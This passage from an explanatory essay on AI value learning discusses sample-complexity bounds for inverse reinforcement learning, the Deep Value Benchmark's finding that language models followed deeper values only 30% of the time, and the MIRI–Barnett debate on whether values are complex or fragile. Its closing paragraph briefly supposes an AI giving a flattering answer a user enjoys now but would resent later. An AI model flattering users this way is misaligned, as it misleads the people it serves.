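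In both cases, the person's true rewards stay fixed while they learn. The results therefore apply to someone discovering what they already like, but not to someone whose values change on reflection, as may happen when a person reads moral philosophy.

### Counting dimensions

Zarncke argues in *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* that a machine could not learn complex values from any realistic amount of data. His estimate uses a formula from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that an expert's reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the situation, such as a car's lane and its distance from the car ahead. An algorithm watches m demonstrations and tries to do as well as the expert. It is enough that:

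m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Here γ determines how far ahead the expert looks, ε is the acceptable shortfall and δ is the chance of failure. With Zarncke's values, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives:

| | 10 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Looking about 10 steps ahead (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| Looking about 100 steps ahead (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

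Going from 10 dimensions to 1,000 multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by 177, which Zarncke rounds to about 200. He concludes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples. He says he is confident in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

Zarncke treats the formula's result as the amount of data a learner needs, but it is an amount that is certainly enough. In Abbeel and Ng's test on a grid with 64 features and γ = 0.99, the formula gives about a billion demonstrations, but their algorithm came close to the expert's performance after only a few. In a driving simulator with 15 features, two minutes of driving were enough for the algorithm to imitate each of five styles, including one in which the driver hit as many cars as possible.

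The tolerance is also much stricter than the 10% Zarncke describes, because ε = 0.1 is an absolute amount in the theorem. When the expert looks about 100 steps ahead, total reward can reach 100, so 0.1 is only 0.1% of the maximum. If the learner may fall short by 10% of the maximum, the 21 billion drops to 2.1 million.

The most serious problem is that a later theorem removes most of the dependence on k. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, prove that a different algorithm needs only:

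m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

The factor k outside the logarithm is gone. ε′ is at most a third of ε, which raises the number of demonstrations required, but going from 10 dimensions to 1,000 now multiplies that number by only 1.8. With the looser tolerance and no other sources of error, 10 dimensions require about 11,000 demonstrations and 1,000 dimensions about 19,000. Syed and Schapire believe that the same improvement applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

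So the formula does not show that values with many dimensions are impossible to learn, but it doesn't show that complex values are easy to learn either, because both theorems assume that someone has already listed the right features. If one feature is "worthwhile happiness", most of the difficulty is in defining that feature, not in learning its weight. Both theorems also guarantee only that the learner performs well, not that it has found the expert's actual values.

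Zarncke proposes a more direct test. If values have about ten dimensions, predictions of a person's choices should improve quickly over the first 150 or so comparisons and then level off.

### Choosing between two explanations that fit

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests what language models infer when two explanations fit a person's choices equally well. Suppose you always choose doctors who take time to explain your options, and they all happen to be family doctors. An assistant might infer that you value making informed decisions, or that you like family doctors. It can find out which is true only by seeing you choose between a family doctor who doesn't explain your options and another kind of doctor who does.

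The researchers built such choices from eleven values and twenty superficial preferences, such as formal or informal language. Six of the values are duties adapted from W. D. Ross, including justice and not harming others, and the rest come from a psychological theory of basic values. A model read 5, 20 or 40 examples in which a user chose, say, an assistant that was harmless and formal over one that was just and informal. It then had to predict whether the same user would choose a harmless, informal assistant or a just, formal one.

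Across 104,725 answers, the nine models followed the deeper value only 30% of the time, and every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing. More examples did not help, and larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25%, and telling them to follow the deeper value raised it only to 33%. The rate varied with the value, from well below average for keeping faith with others to 51% for tradition.

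This tests the models' priors, because both explanations fit the examples perfectly. "Likes formal language" may be an easier pattern to find than "cares about avoiding harm". If so, a preference for simple explanations would make a value learner worse at finding values. Ashkinaze and colleagues say the cause is unclear. The models could accurately match values to the options when told which values were involved, so their difficulty seems to be inferring a value that nobody has named.

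The test is also harder than ordinary life, where a value and a superficial feature rarely go together every time. Some people do care more about an assistant's tone, so following the superficial feature is sometimes correct. In one check, people who knew the user's values predicted 91% of choices, but the check didn't test how well they would predict if they had to infer the values first. The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones, so the 30% figure may not describe current models.

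### Whether language models made values simple

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had already weakened the case that complex values make AI dangerous. Yudkowsky had illustrated the problem with a wish-granting device. Its owner asks it to get their mother out of a burning building, and it throws her out because the owner didn't say she should survive. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, usually did what people meant and could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. Developers could use such a model's judgments of outcomes as a description of human values instead of writing one themselves.

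Barnett separated the problem of specifying what people value from the problem of getting a machine to care about it. He thought that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, had once described both as hard and should now admit the first was easier than they had expected. They usually reply that they always expected a very intelligent machine to understand human values, and that getting it to care was the hard part. Yudkowsky has since added that the story was about how much information it takes to make a machine want the right thing.

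Nate Soares, also of MIRI, distinguished complexity from fragility in an online discussion of the same question. A complex concept can be easy to learn, but a machine that learns it will also learn many similar concepts, such as what people think they want, or what their choices reveal when they act badly. If value is fragile, mistakenly giving the machine one of these as its goal could lose nearly everything of value.

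Soares also agreed that the length of a description depends on the language. Human values might be very complex in an ordinary programming language but simple in terms of the concepts a language model has already learned. In the earlier notation, K(x) would be large and K(x | y) small. Soares said he would then call value complex and add that this turned out not to be a great obstacle, though he wouldn't object to someone else calling it simple.

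But Soares doubted that language models had shown this yet. Monkeys behave in ways that spread their genes, and even make sacrifices for relatives, without a concept of genetic fitness. A language model might likewise give sensible moral answers without having a concept that would still give good results if a powerful machine pursued it to the limit. His opponent replied that monkeys could never have understood genetic fitness, whereas a model that understands human writing must understand the concepts in it.

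That reply is convincing for everyday concepts but less so for what people would value after long reflection, since nobody has written that down. Barnett's evidence likewise supports the view that machines can learn complex values, but gives little reason to think that those values have a short description.

A simplicity prior could also measure the length of a hypothesis in a model's own concepts. "What people would value on reflection" would then be a short hypothesis, but "what people say they want" and "what people would approve of if asked" would be at least as short. The prior would therefore give no reason to favor the first, and evidence that fits all three equally well wouldn't help. Developers would need cases where the hypotheses make different predictions, such as a flattering answer that a user enjoys now but would resent after learning the facts.
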